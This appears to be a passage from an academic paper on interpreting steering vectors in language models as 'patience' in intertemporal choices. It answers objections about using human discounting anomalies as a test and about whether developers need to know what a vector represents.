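A critic could object that anomalies found in people are a poor basis for testing a language model. People may pay bills early because they dislike owing money, and may demand more for a delay because reasons to take the money now come to mind first. A language model has no debts and may lack these processes. Any anomalies it shows could be imitations of human text, so a vector that changed them might only change the imitation. The test would also be least informative for a model with a single consistent discount rate, which would show few anomalies even though its patience would be the easiest to define.

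A patient model may not behave like a patient person, but the test doesn't need human behaviour as a norm. It compares the steered model with the same model before steering, and its predictions come from an equation for the model's choices. A gap in the model's discounting that ran in the opposite direction from the human one would work just as well, if it was reliable. The checks on dominated options and payments don't rely on human psychology, so they would still work on a model with no anomalies.

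The objection does limit the conclusions. If a frame gap is an imitation, its response to steering may follow rules that the choice model lacks, so an unexpected change is weak evidence against interpreting the vector as patience. The label "patience" should also mean only a lower discount rate in the language model's choices, not restraint or foresight. These limits do not affect using the vector to shift a model's recommendations, or simulations of human participants. Human anomalies are the right standard for those simulations because the aim is to reproduce them.

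### Does a useful vector need a construct?

The second objection, from engineering, is that developers don't need to know what the vector represents. If they want a financial assistant to recommend waiting more often, they can add the vector, measure the recommendations and stop when they are satisfied, just as they use a well-tested prompt without asking what construct lies behind it. Venkatesh and Kurapath also showed that many different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a model's outputs, so looking for the one that represents patience may be pointless. On this view, better tests of the product would be more useful than a theory of the vector.

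This seems right for a fixed task. If the assistant answers only one kind of question, and the developers can test a representative sample, the name of the vector adds nothing. The main alternative to the vector is then a prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian found that in larger models prompting controlled summaries about as well as steering did, with negligible damage to quality. Combining the two gave the strongest control at moderate steering strengths.

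The name matters when developers rely on the vector in cases they haven't tested. In the invented results, sets A and B have identical first rows, so a developer who tested only receipts could not tell them apart. On bills, the first vector makes the assistant less likely to recommend paying $63 in 240 days instead of $42 today, while the second raises the share of answers recommending the later payment from 76 to 89 percent. A developer who calls the vector "patience" is predicting how it will affect answers about bills, and the checks test that prediction.

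Using a steering vector to read a model's time preference also requires more evidence than successful steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal representation of time while it runs and intervening if the representation drifts. But two vectors can have the same effect when added and still give different readings of the same activation. If v₀ is a direction that doesn't affect the outputs, the projections h · v and h · (v + v₀) differ whenever the activation h has a component along v₀. Monitoring therefore requires separate evidence that the reading tracks the model's time preference. A developer who only adds the vector, within a range of tasks and strengths already tested, doesn't need that evidence.
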